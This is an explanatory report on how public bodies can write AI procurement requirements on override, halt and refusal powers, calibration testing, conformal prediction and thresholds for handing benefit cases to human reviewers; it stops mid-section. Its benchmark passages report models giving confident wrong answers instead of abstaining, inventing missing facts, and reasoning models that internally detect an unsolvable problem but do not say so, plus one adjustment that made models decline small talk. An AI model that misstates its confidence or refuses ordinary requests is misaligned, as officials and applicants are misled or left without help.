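# Procurement requirements for public-sector AI: who may halt or refuse, and when

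## From policy aim to contract requirement

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside firms. Public bodies in the United States get most of their artificial intelligence this way because few of them can build it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, found that five of the seven cities they studied could not develop their own AI. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026), the UK awarded 521 public contracts for AI in 2025, worth £1.17 billion, double its spending the year before, and US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024.

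When a government buys an AI system, a requirement is a property or behaviour that it makes a condition of the contract and can check. Familiar requirements concern accuracy (how often the system is right) and explainability (whether people can follow its reasons). A contract can also settle questions of authority: how unsure the system may be before it must pass a case to a person, what it may decline to do, who can block one of its decisions, and who can switch it off.

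The buyer is the contracting authority, such as a ministry or a city. The supplier is the firm that signs the contract. It often resells a model trained by another firm, the model developer, which may have no agreement with the government. Officials are the public employees who work with the system's outputs.

### How a public body buys an AI system

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) divides a purchase into six stages: needs assessment, tender specification, supplier evaluation, contracting, acceptance testing and operational monitoring.

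In the needs assessment, the authority works out what job it wants done and where people must keep a say. US federal agencies follow a White House memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025), which has them convene a team of specialists to judge early whether the system will have "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the system's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on, for example, someone's access to housing, credit, work or government services. High-impact uses require minimum safeguards. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) lists additional human oversight among them and notes that pilots of limited scale and duration do not have to meet the full set.

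Next the authority writes the tender, usually a request for proposals that describes what it needs and invites firms to bid. The Office of Management and Budget urges agencies to describe the results they want and leave the method to the bidders. That makes sense for speed or error rates, but it is riskier for decision-making authority, because there the buyer cares about the method itself (who approves what, and when).

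Officials then compare the bids. In one city, a procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how ten employees each score every proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then meet to pick three firms for a live demonstration. Bidders' answers about who can stop the system affect their scores only if that question is among the criteria. Federal agencies must also test the proposed systems as far as practicable.

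The contract turns promises into duties that a court can enforce. Both sides tend to start from templates, and the details can surprise the buyer later. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract allowed it only five support calls. How much of the contract the buyer can shape depends on the product. For an off-the-shelf tool, the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* advises a gap analysis, a comparison of the vendor's standard licence with the buyer's needs. A buyer of a customised system can write those needs into the contract and borrow from published model clauses, such as the European Union's.

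Before the system goes live, representative users run it through realistic scenarios. If the contract requires an override, a sensible acceptance test is to give a user a wrong recommendation and check whether they can replace it at working speed.

Federal contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly throughout its life, using test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble live cases. The Office of Management and Budget also encourages agencies to make vendors return to an earlier version when a new one falls short, and asks them, where practicable, to set criteria for retiring a system. Neither provision gives an official a way to stop the system immediately.

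### From principle to clause

Policy aims usually start out as principles, such as "humans should stay in control." That principle is useless in a tender because no bidder will object to it and no tester can check it. Abbasi and colleagues describe the solution as a chain from ethical principle to interaction requirement to procurement clause. For instance, the principle of human agency becomes a requirement that officials can override the system. In a case-handling system, that requirement then becomes a clause an auditor can check: a human operator can override every recommendation, and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The logging matters as much as the override, because without both entries nobody could later work out how often officials disagreed with the system.

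An authority can include an override clause in a purchase in several ways. If the override is a mandatory requirement, the authority disqualifies any bid without one. If it is an evaluation criterion, a bid scores more points when its override is easier to use. If it is an acceptance condition, the authority does not put the system into service until users have shown in a test that the override works.

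Human oversight is one of five areas that the taxonomy covers. The others are transparency, the competence and mental workload of users, traceability, and predictability when the system changes. On oversight, the buyer has to define four things:

- the decision points at which a person must confirm or authorise an output;
- the means to override, suspend or disable automated recommendations;
- the escalation paths for uncertainty, conflict or unusual behaviour of the system;
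- control rights for each role, in line with that role's responsibilities.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that if the buyer leaves these open, the supplier may build controls that nobody can use, because the interface is poor or there is too little time to act. This is plausible, but they derived the taxonomy from existing literature and leave empirical validation to future work, so the paper contains no evidence that a contract with all four items leads to better oversight than a contract with one vague sentence. For now, it is useful as a list of what a buyer can ask for.

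### Why accuracy and explanations do not settle who decides

In this hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month. It wants a system that recommends granting or denying each one and attaches a confidence score, which estimates how likely the recommendation is to be right. Its reviewers can properly examine 1,500 cases a month.

Two suppliers submit bids that tie on accuracy and explainability. Both resell the same model, so both systems are right in 94% of cases and give the same explanation for each recommendation. Supplier A's system sends decision letters automatically, so 600 wrong letters go out each month before anyone has read them. Supplier B's system holds every letter until a reviewer approves it, so it makes no decisions on its own.

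B's version is not obviously better. The reviewers can handle only 1,500 of the 10,000 files that arrive each month, so either 8,500 applicants join the queue every month or the reviewers start approving letters they have barely looked at. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, spreading the same hours over all 10,000 files leaves three minutes for each. An office that specified only accuracy and explainability would get one of these two arrangements without choosing it.

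A middle course is for the system to act alone when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to the reviewers, as long as there are no more than 1,500 of them. This requires an uncertainty threshold, the confidence level below which the system may not act alone, which should be set according to how harmful a wrong grant and a wrong denial would be. The contract must also specify the default on silence, meaning what happens to an output when no person acts on it. If the reviewers fall behind, a recommended denial might take effect after ten days, or it might wait, and that difference could easily matter more to the applicant than a percentage point of accuracy.

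### Six powers that "human oversight" runs together

"Human oversight" can mean several different powers, and some related powers belong to the system or its supplier. These powers differ in who acts, what they act on, and why.

| Power | Who acts | On what | For what reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention: giving no answer | The system | One case | Doubt about the answer |
| Hand-over: passing the case to a person, with or without a recommendation | The system | One case | Usually doubt; sometimes a rule that a person must see such cases |
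| Refusal: declining a task | The system or its supplier | One task, or a whole kind of task | A rule about what the system should do |
| Veto: keeping an output from taking effect | An official | One case | The official's doubt, or a rule that the output breaks |
| Override: replacing an output with another decision | An official | One case | The same as for a veto |
| Halt: stopping the system | A person with the right to order it | The whole system or one of its functions | Failure, or signs of it |

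In the benefits office, a system that abstains on a difficult application and leaves it in a folder has complied with a requirement to abstain. Only a hand-over sends the application to a reviewer. After a veto on a denial, somebody still has to decide the application, whereas an override can turn the denial into a grant.

A system refuses a task because a rule forbids it, however confident it is in the answer. For example, it might be able to guess an applicant's religion from a surname with high accuracy but still decline to do so, and lowering the uncertainty threshold would not change that.

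A halt works on a larger scale than the other interventions. Suppose a software update causes the system to misread income figures. Reviewers who override one file at a time will correct at most 1,500 of the month's 10,000 cases, and the errors in the others will remain. Someone has to stop the system, which requires a stop right (a legal or contractual entitlement to order a halt) and a fallback (a process that does the work in the meantime).

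Compared with this table, the four oversight items from Abbasi and colleagues look rather coarse. They put overriding one recommendation and disabling all of them on a single line, so a drafter who copies that line could end up with a system that allows individual overrides but can't be turned off. None of the four items covers refusal.

### Procurement as a place where policy is made

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that purchases settle questions that seem to belong to a legislature or a regulator. Agencies, they write, buy machine-learning systems with a "procurement mindset", treating them as machinery for a well-defined function, even though choices built into the systems determine policy. The agencies usually have no input into how a system treats uncertainty, which errors it favours, or where its confidence thresholds lie.

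Their clearest example is Rekognition, the face-matching software that Amazon sold to police departments. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union tested it at its default confidence threshold of 80% and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a database of arrestees. A disproportionate number of the false matches were African-American and Latino members. Amazon's own documentation recommended a threshold of 99% for many law enforcement uses. A department that kept the default accepted a balance between false matches and missed ones that nobody in government had chosen.

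The rules around a system can have the same effect. A jurisdiction may require judges to justify on the record any departure from a software-generated risk score. The judge keeps formal decision authority, the legal power to settle the case, but using it now takes time and exposes the judge to blame if the person released commits another crime. Some of the real authority, the power to determine what happens, shifts to the score. Anyone who writes an override clause faces this problem, because a right to disagree is less useful when exercising it takes time or invites blame.

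Part of the trouble is that the US Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from the public notice and comment that agencies must provide when they make rules. An agency that would have to seek comment on a threshold in a regulation can therefore adopt the same threshold through a vendor's settings without doing so. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such choices as policy, with stated reasons and public input. They also call for "contestable" systems, in which staff can see and change such settings.

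The evidence cited for the claim that buyers know little about what they buy is a records study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, which covered six algorithmic programs at 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm along with details of how it was developed. This is good evidence that buyers lack knowledge, but weaker evidence that better tenders would solve the problem.

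One argument for turning policy aims into contract requirements is the size of the customer. The US Defense Department is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) noted that the department's contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

### The tools that never go through a tender

All of this assumes a tender, but often there isn't one. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of their seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and concluded that most AI tools enter city government by other routes. Employees buy cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card, sign up for free services, accept donations, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. When a purchase is below the cost threshold for a tender, the city generally accepts the vendor's terms unchanged.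 Piggyback contracts often leave no room to add new terms.

The best-known case is from New Orleans, where the police used predictive software from the data firm Palantir to decide where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) recounts that Palantir had donated the software. Because the city paid nothing, the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council, never applied, and council members did not know about the arrangement. Vendors also add AI features to products that a city already has under contract. The federal rules have a similar gap, since the Office of Management and Budget exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

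It is unclear how far this undercuts the case for contract requirements. The word "most" rests on interviews, not a count of purchases, and the researchers recruited through their own contacts, which tilted the sample towards large cities. A system that handles 10,000 benefit applications a month would also probably cost too much to buy with a purchasing card. But price is a poor guide to consequences, as New Orleans shows. A reviewer in the benefits office who pastes a hard case into a free chatbot and follows its advice has brought in a second AI system that no contract clause covers.

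Even in formal tenders, cities that had learned to ask vendors for performance figures often could not judge the answers. One privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department needed someone able to say "what is acceptable here in terms of accuracy, error rates, thresholds". The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells goes further. As Orla Lynskey summarised his position in a 2024 review for Jotwell, he argues that when the buyer cannot turn a principle into technical measures, the supplier does it, following industry standards if there are any and its own preferences if there are none. On that view, even after a principle has become a contract clause, the supplier controls how the clause is implemented in software.

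Contracts also bind only the parties who sign them, as Tillipman stresses in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). A developer whose model is part of another firm's platform may have a separate agreement with that firm, on different terms.

The power to refuse a purchase seems to have made a difference in the cities. One IT director, whose city required an AI review, turned down a product when the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could object but had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews separate from the formal tender process. Such reviews can also cover free and low-cost tools, but they still depend on someone reporting the tool. One city ran its review through the central system that already handled its purchases,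 and an employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came in. Most of the other cities had no system this centralised.

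## Measuring a system's uncertainty

Letting the benefits system act alone when its confidence is high works only if its confidence scores reflect how often it is right. A system can attach 97% to every recommendation and still get a fifth of them wrong. If the contract mentions only "uncertainty", the office will struggle to show that the supplier has breached it.

### Where the doubt comes from

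Statisticians usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more training data. If the office has decided only 40 claims from self-employed fishermen, a system trained on its records has little data for judging the next one, and 4,000 more such claims would help. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how many similar cases the developer adds. Suppose the form asks for last month's income, but eligibility depends on income over the next six months. Two applicants with identical forms can then deserve different decisions, and training the system on more of these forms would not help it distinguish them.

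A better form might reduce aleatoric uncertainty by collecting more information. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric kind. The boundary between the two therefore depends on what information the system receives. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's exact physical state and can predict how it will land.

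A case can also be unlike anything in the training data. For example, parliament might create a new disability payment, and the system will never have seen an applicant who receives it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether a model's variables and categories are adequate. A confidence score can easily miss this doubt, because the system computes the score using those same categories. The system has to split 100% between "grant" and "deny", and it can still put 98% on one of them when the case is unfamiliar.

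Different kinds of doubt need different remedies, such as more training data, another document from the applicant, or a person who notices that the categories don't fit. A contract can require the system to report which kind of doubt applies, but then it also has to specify the formula. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a situation where two plausible models remain and each assigns all its probability to a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many plausible models remain.

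### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. For example, about 80% of the recommendations it makes with 80% confidence are right. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a predicted probability f(X), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X).

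No real system meets this exactly, so testers measure the shortfall. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). In practice, testers sort the cases into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

where n is the number of cases, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that the system got right, and cₖ its average confidence in them. Suppose the benefits office tests its 94%-accurate system on 1,000 applications for which it knows the right decision:

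| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Share right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97–100% | 600 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 1.20 |
| 90–97% | 250 | 93% | 94% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 70–90% | 100 | 80% | 84% | 4 | 0.40 |
| 50–70% | 50 | 65% | 78% | 13 | 0.65 |
| All | 1,000 | | 94% | | 2.50 |

An error of 2.5 points is more serious than it sounds, because the top row contains the letters that the system would send by itself. The system's confidence in that row implies 6 wrong decisions out of 600, but it made 18. The largest gap, in the bottom row, matters much less because a reviewer would see those cases anyway.

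A system can also easily get a low ECE without being useful. One that attached 94% confidence to every application would be perfectly calibrated, but the office could not use those figures to choose which applications to review. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The constant system scores 0.056 and the one in the table about 0.055, so the system with the worse ECE has a slightly better Brier score.

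A small sample also limits what the office can certify. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true binned error is no more than √(2 ln(1/δ) / n) above the measured one. For 1,000 cases and 95% certainty, that margin is 7.7 points, so the office could certify only that the error is below about 10 points. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 2.4 points. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, and the true error is probably much closer to the measured one. Still, a supplier that advertises an ECE of 1% from a few hundred cases has shown very little. Errors can also cancel within a bin, for example when the system is overconfident about one group of applicants and underconfident about another.

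Suppliers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. The simplest method replaces each score with the share of answers the system got right in that bin on fresh data, so 99% in the table would become 97%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes any model's rough confidence scores and produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the steps. For example, an office with three possible outcomes (full award, partial award and denial) might tolerate lists that miss the right one 2% of the time (α = 0.02).

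1. The office holds out n = 1,000 decided applications that the developer did not use in training.
2. For each one, it takes the probability that the system gave to the correct outcome and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the system was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the scores from low to high and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 981st. Say this score, the quantile, is 0.70.
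4. For each new application, the system lists every outcome with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. This list is the prediction set.

If an applicant's possible outcomes have probabilities of 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, the prediction set contains one outcome, and the system can act on it. If the probabilities are 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07, the set contains two outcomes, which is a natural reason to call in a reviewer.

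The set is guaranteed to contain the correct outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α. If no scores tie, the probability is at most 1/(n + 1) higher than that. The guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces large sets. The probability is an average over possible held-out samples, so the actual rate varies with the sample. For a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates found that 1,000 held-out cases typically give an actual rate between 88% and 92%, and they recommend using roughly that many cases.

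The guarantee is also an average over applicants, which matters more for a public body. In their example, group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%. If the sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B, they still meet a 90% guarantee. The remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group, which requires enough held-out cases from each. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual without further assumptions.

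The 2% also covers all cases, not just those that the system decides alone. Suppose 1,500 of the month's 10,000 applications get longer sets, and these always include the right outcome. All 200 permitted misses could then fall among the 8,500 that the system decides alone, a rate of 2.4%.

The proof assumes that new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. If a factory closes and 2,000 people claim for the first time, the old scores no longer represent the applicants and the guarantee no longer applies. Statisticians can reweight the held-out cases if they know how the population has shifted, but the office would usually learn this only afterwards.

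### Reading doubt from a language model

These methods need a probability for each outcome. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and there are several ways to get a confidence score from it.

One way to measure a system's uncertainty is to use the probabilities that the model calculates for each possible next token. If the answer is a single word such as "deny", the probability of that word can serve as the confidence score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a measure of how spread out these probabilities are separates right from wrong answers much better than asking the model to state its confidence. But many commercial models don't expose the probabilities, and a supplier that resells such a model can't pass them on.

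The office can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's dissertation, all wrong. Disagreement like that is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model may misapply a rule the same way ten times. Ten runs also cost ten times as much as one. Repeated runs can differ even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer such questions correctly every time.

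The easiest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it for a percentage, but that percentage is just more generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. Small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal signal of its accuracy can differ from the confidence it states, and that adjusting the output to match the signal reduces the error. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which few buyers have.

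The larger models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting a percentage confidence with every answer. Some questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models scored worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest.

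*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was correct or higher for wrong answers. The case study covered one unusual task, judging an author's age, so it doesn't contradict ConfidenceBench, but it suggests that good calibration on general questions may not carry over to benefit claims. A clause that tells a model to acknowledge uncertainty, as US federal terms do, doesn't ensure that the model expresses more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong.

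Decision models, a newer product, may suit public offices better. They are language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of options and return a confidence score instead of text. *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one that can route requests. *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that decision models received more than a quarter of October's requests on one large AI routing service.

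Because these models attach a probability to every option, outsiders can measure their calibration directly. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scores each answer as 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where p is the probability of the chosen option and c is 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not. A wrong answer earns 32 points at 60% confidence and about 1 point at 99%. A benefits office could use the same formula to compare bids.

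### Do current models know when they do not know?

A calibrated percentage is of little use if the model answers questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had unknown answers or false premises, some were out of date or subjective, and others lacked context or didn't make clear what the user wanted. A second model judged whether each response was an abstention and matched human judgement 88% of the time.

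Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they came from, even in mathematics and science, where that training had made them more accurate. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then gave a definite answer. An instruction describing when to abstain helped and caused few needless abstentions.

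Those models are old, but later tests found similar behaviour. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 images, each with an instruction for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of the cases where the object was missing, but in only 2.6% of those where the instruction could refer to more than one object. Models in the GPT 5.4 family again abstained less when they used more reasoning effort.

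*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 plausible but invented terms and names, including legal terms such as "reversion nullius", none of which was found in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small and mid-sized models treated them as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. So an official who asks "What does this rule mean?" is more likely to get an invented answer than one who first asks whether the rule exists. The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, but the models that abstained most also tended to abstain more on real terms.

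The newest results show rapid progress. Artificial Analysis (2025) runs a test of factual knowledge that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. By April 2026, the leading model scored 33. In December, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2, on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

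That model answered 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. So in over half of the cases where it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon did so in only 4% of such cases. This rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can also keep it low by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

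Buyers may be part of the reason models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests which count only right answers reward guessing, because declining to answer scores nothing. A tender can do the same. Suppose one bidder's system decides every application and gets 6% wrong, while another bidder's system declines to decide 5%, gets 3% wrong and gets 92% right. If the tender counts only correct decisions, the first system wins by 94% to 92%, even though it makes twice as many wrong decisions.

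Simply making a model abstain more often is no solution either, because it can also abstain when it should answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adjustment inside the model that raised abstention from 0–44% to 88–98% on questions that called for it, but also from at most 14% to 64–90% on small talk. One model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by explaining that it had no prior conversation or context.

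### Hard cases

Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 applicants are foster carers, whose allowances the system misreads as wages. The system is 99% confident in their cases but right in only 70%, so 30 carers get wrong letters. This changes the overall calibration error by at most 0.29 percentage points, and a random test of 1,000 cases would include only about ten carers. No confidence threshold would catch these errors. The office has to know in advance that foster carers are worth checking and sample more of them. A conformal guarantee for foster carers alone, based on 1,000 held-out cases, would use ten months of their applications.

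Calibration compares a system's confidence with the right answer, so it cannot be measured on a question of law that has no settled answer. For example, tribunals may disagree on whether an applicant's regular gifts through a crowdfunding site count as income. The office could use past decisions as the standard, but then 90% confidence would mean only that officials usually deny such claims, which may predict the outcome well but be a poor legal basis for deciding the case. More data would not help, because the question needs a decision by someone entitled to make it. The office should probably list the disputed questions it knows of and send those cases to a person whatever the score. In AbstentionBench, models were relatively good at recognising questions with no known answer, but a disputed rule may look like a settled one in the case file.

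An incomplete file is much more common and should be the easiest case, because the system only has to ask for what is missing, such as a bank statement. Yet models did especially badly when context was missing. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, they almost never abstained, and the usual training to follow instructions made one family of models worse on questions with missing context. Models often invented the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't indicate this in their answers. A guess could lead to a wrong denial for the applicant, and giving a reviewer the same incomplete file would only add delay.

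### What a buyer can demand and check

The most useful requirement is a calibration test on the office's own recent cases, which the supplier has not seen. Two reviewers should decide each case afresh, because past decisions contain mistakes. At 20 minutes a review, 1,000 cases would take about 670 hours, or two-thirds of the office's monthly reviewing capacity, for each round. The contract should specify who pays for this work. It should also entitle the office to the system's underlying probabilities, or at least to a confidence score for every case.

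The supplier's report should contain the expected calibration error (ECE), the full table of bins, and the error rate among the cases that the system would decide alone. The office needs the same figures for each group it has reason to worry about, with the number of cases beside each figure. The test should include extra cases from small groups, because a result from only ten foster carers can suggest a problem but can't rule one out.

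The office can detect some failures only by planting test cases. It can take complete files, remove one necessary document from each and count how often the system asks for it, much as Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable questions by deleting context. It can cite a regulation that doesn't exist, or reorder the options to see whether the decision changes. The test should also include unaltered files, because otherwise a system that always asks for more documents would pass.

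All of this applies to only one version of the model. ConfidenceBench found that a newer model can be worse calibrated than its predecessors, and conformal scores from the old version don't carry over to the new one. The contract should require the supplier to announce each model update and hold it back until the office has repeated the tests. A reseller would therefore have to find out when the developer changes the model.

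The applicants can change between updates, so the office should keep reviewing a random sample of the cases that the system decided alone. Reviewers would not otherwise see those cases, which include the mistakes it made with high confidence.

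## Thresholds for handing a case to a person

Once the benefits office has tested its system's confidence scores, it has to choose the score below which a case goes to a reviewer. The right threshold depends on how much harm mistakes cause and how much staff time reviews take, so a round number like 90% or 95% may be wrong.

### Weighing errors against reviews

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, is the standard way to set the threshold for any system that can either classify a case or decline to. As *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates it, the system should decline whenever the expected loss from its answer is at least as large as the loss from declining.

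In the benefits office, let p be the probability that the system's decision is right, E the cost of a wrong decision and R the cost of a review. If the system decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. It should therefore act alone only if

(1 − p) × E < R, which means p > 1 − R/E.

If a wrong decision costs £500 on average, including the appeal and the applicant's losses, and a review costs £40 in staff time, the confidence cut-off is 1 − 40/500 = 0.92. At 95% confidence the expected cost of an error is £25, so a £40 review isn't worth it. At 85% it is £75, so the review is worthwhile.

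This assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they get 4% of cases wrong, each review costs another 0.04 × £500 = £20, or £60 in all, and the cut-off falls to 0.88. With these reviewers, no cut-off above 0.96 makes sense however much an error costs, because above that point the system is right more often than they are.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose a wrong denial costs £1,000 because the applicant falls behind on rent, a wrong grant costs £250, and a review still costs £60. The system may then deny an application without review only if it is more than 94% confident, but it may grant one if it is more than 76% confident. The cost of review can vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this.

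The p in the formula is the actual probability of being right, which differs from a badly calibrated score. Suppose the system gives a group of cases a score of 0.95 but gets only 85% of them right. The office expects errors to cost £25 per case, but they cost £75. All of these cases should have gone to review, and the office and its applicants lose £15,000 for every thousand that didn't. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

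The scores don't have to be exact everywhere, because only mistakes that put a case on the wrong side of the cut-off matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a cut-off at 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. The office should therefore test plenty of cases that score just above 0.88, where slight overconfidence is enough to do damage. It must still sample the high scores, or it will miss groups like the foster carers from the earlier example.

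### How many cases the system decides, and how many it gets wrong

A higher cut-off usually means fewer errors among the cases that the system decides alone, but it also means that the system decides fewer cases. The share it decides is its coverage. The 1,000 test cases from the calibration table give the following results, counting £500 for each of the system's errors and £60 for each review:

| The system acts alone at | Cases it decides | Errors among them | Error rate | Total cost |
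|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% confidence or more | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | £33,000 |
| 90% or more | 850 | 33 | 3.9% | £25,500 |
| 70% or more | 950 | 49 | 5.2% | £27,500 |
| Any confidence | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | £30,000 |

The cheapest row in the table is the 90% threshold, which is also the closest to the calculated cut-off of 0.88. Raising the threshold to 97% would send 250 more cases to reviewers, who would get 10 of them wrong where the system would get 15 wrong. Avoiding those five errors would cost £10,000 in staff time, or £2,000 each. An office that thinks a wrong decision does more than £2,000 of harm should choose the 97% threshold.

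Many offices won't have an agreed figure for that harm. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that error costs are usually unknown in practice, and *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) notes that designing a cost function for every problem may not be feasible. A buyer can still ask each bidder for the error rate at every level of coverage and decide from that.

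The contract needs to set both a maximum error rate (3.5%) and a minimum share of cases the system must decide (95%). If it sets only one, the supplier can meet the error limit by handing almost every case to a person, or meet the minimum by letting the system guess.

### A threshold is also a staffing commitment

In the office's test, 15% of the cases scored below 90%. At 10,000 applications a month, that is 1,500 cases, the most the reviewers can handle. Suppose a change in the benefit rules then brings in less familiar applications, and 2,000 a month score below 88%. That is 500 more than the reviewers can handle.

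If the office lets these cases wait, the queue grows by 500 a month and reaches 6,000 after a year, which is four months of work for the whole team.

The office can instead let the system decide the cases its reviewers don't have time for. The sensible way is to give reviewers the 1,500 cases with the lowest scores, which lowers the actual cut-off from the contract's 0.88 to the score of the 1,500th case. If that score is 0.83 and the remaining 500 cases average 0.855, each of those cases costs £72.50 in expected errors instead of £60 for a review, and the office loses £6,250 a month.

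The third option is to hire more reviewers. At 20 minutes a case, 500 reviews take about 167 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. If £40 covers the full cost of a review, including recruitment and training, hiring is the cheapest of the three options unless waiting does applicants almost no harm.

Recent research builds reviewers' limited capacity into the rule for handing over cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to pass cases to reviewers who may be busy, so the consequences of handing over a case depend on the queue. On a quiet day, it might take little more than £40 of staff time. When there is a six-week backlog, it also delays that applicant and everyone behind them. The paper also describes related work by Reid and colleagues (2024), who set a total budget for consulting people, and by Alves and colleagues (2024), who limited each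 expert's workload.

A cut-off that changes with the length of the queue is efficient but hard to reconcile with equal treatment. Of two people with identical claims, one could get a human reviewer in March and the other an automatic denial in April because April was busier. A commercial call centre can accept that difference, but a public office would have to defend it to a tribunal. The office might do better to keep the cut-off constant and use the backlog as evidence that it needs more staff.

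### Sending the case to whoever is likelier to be right

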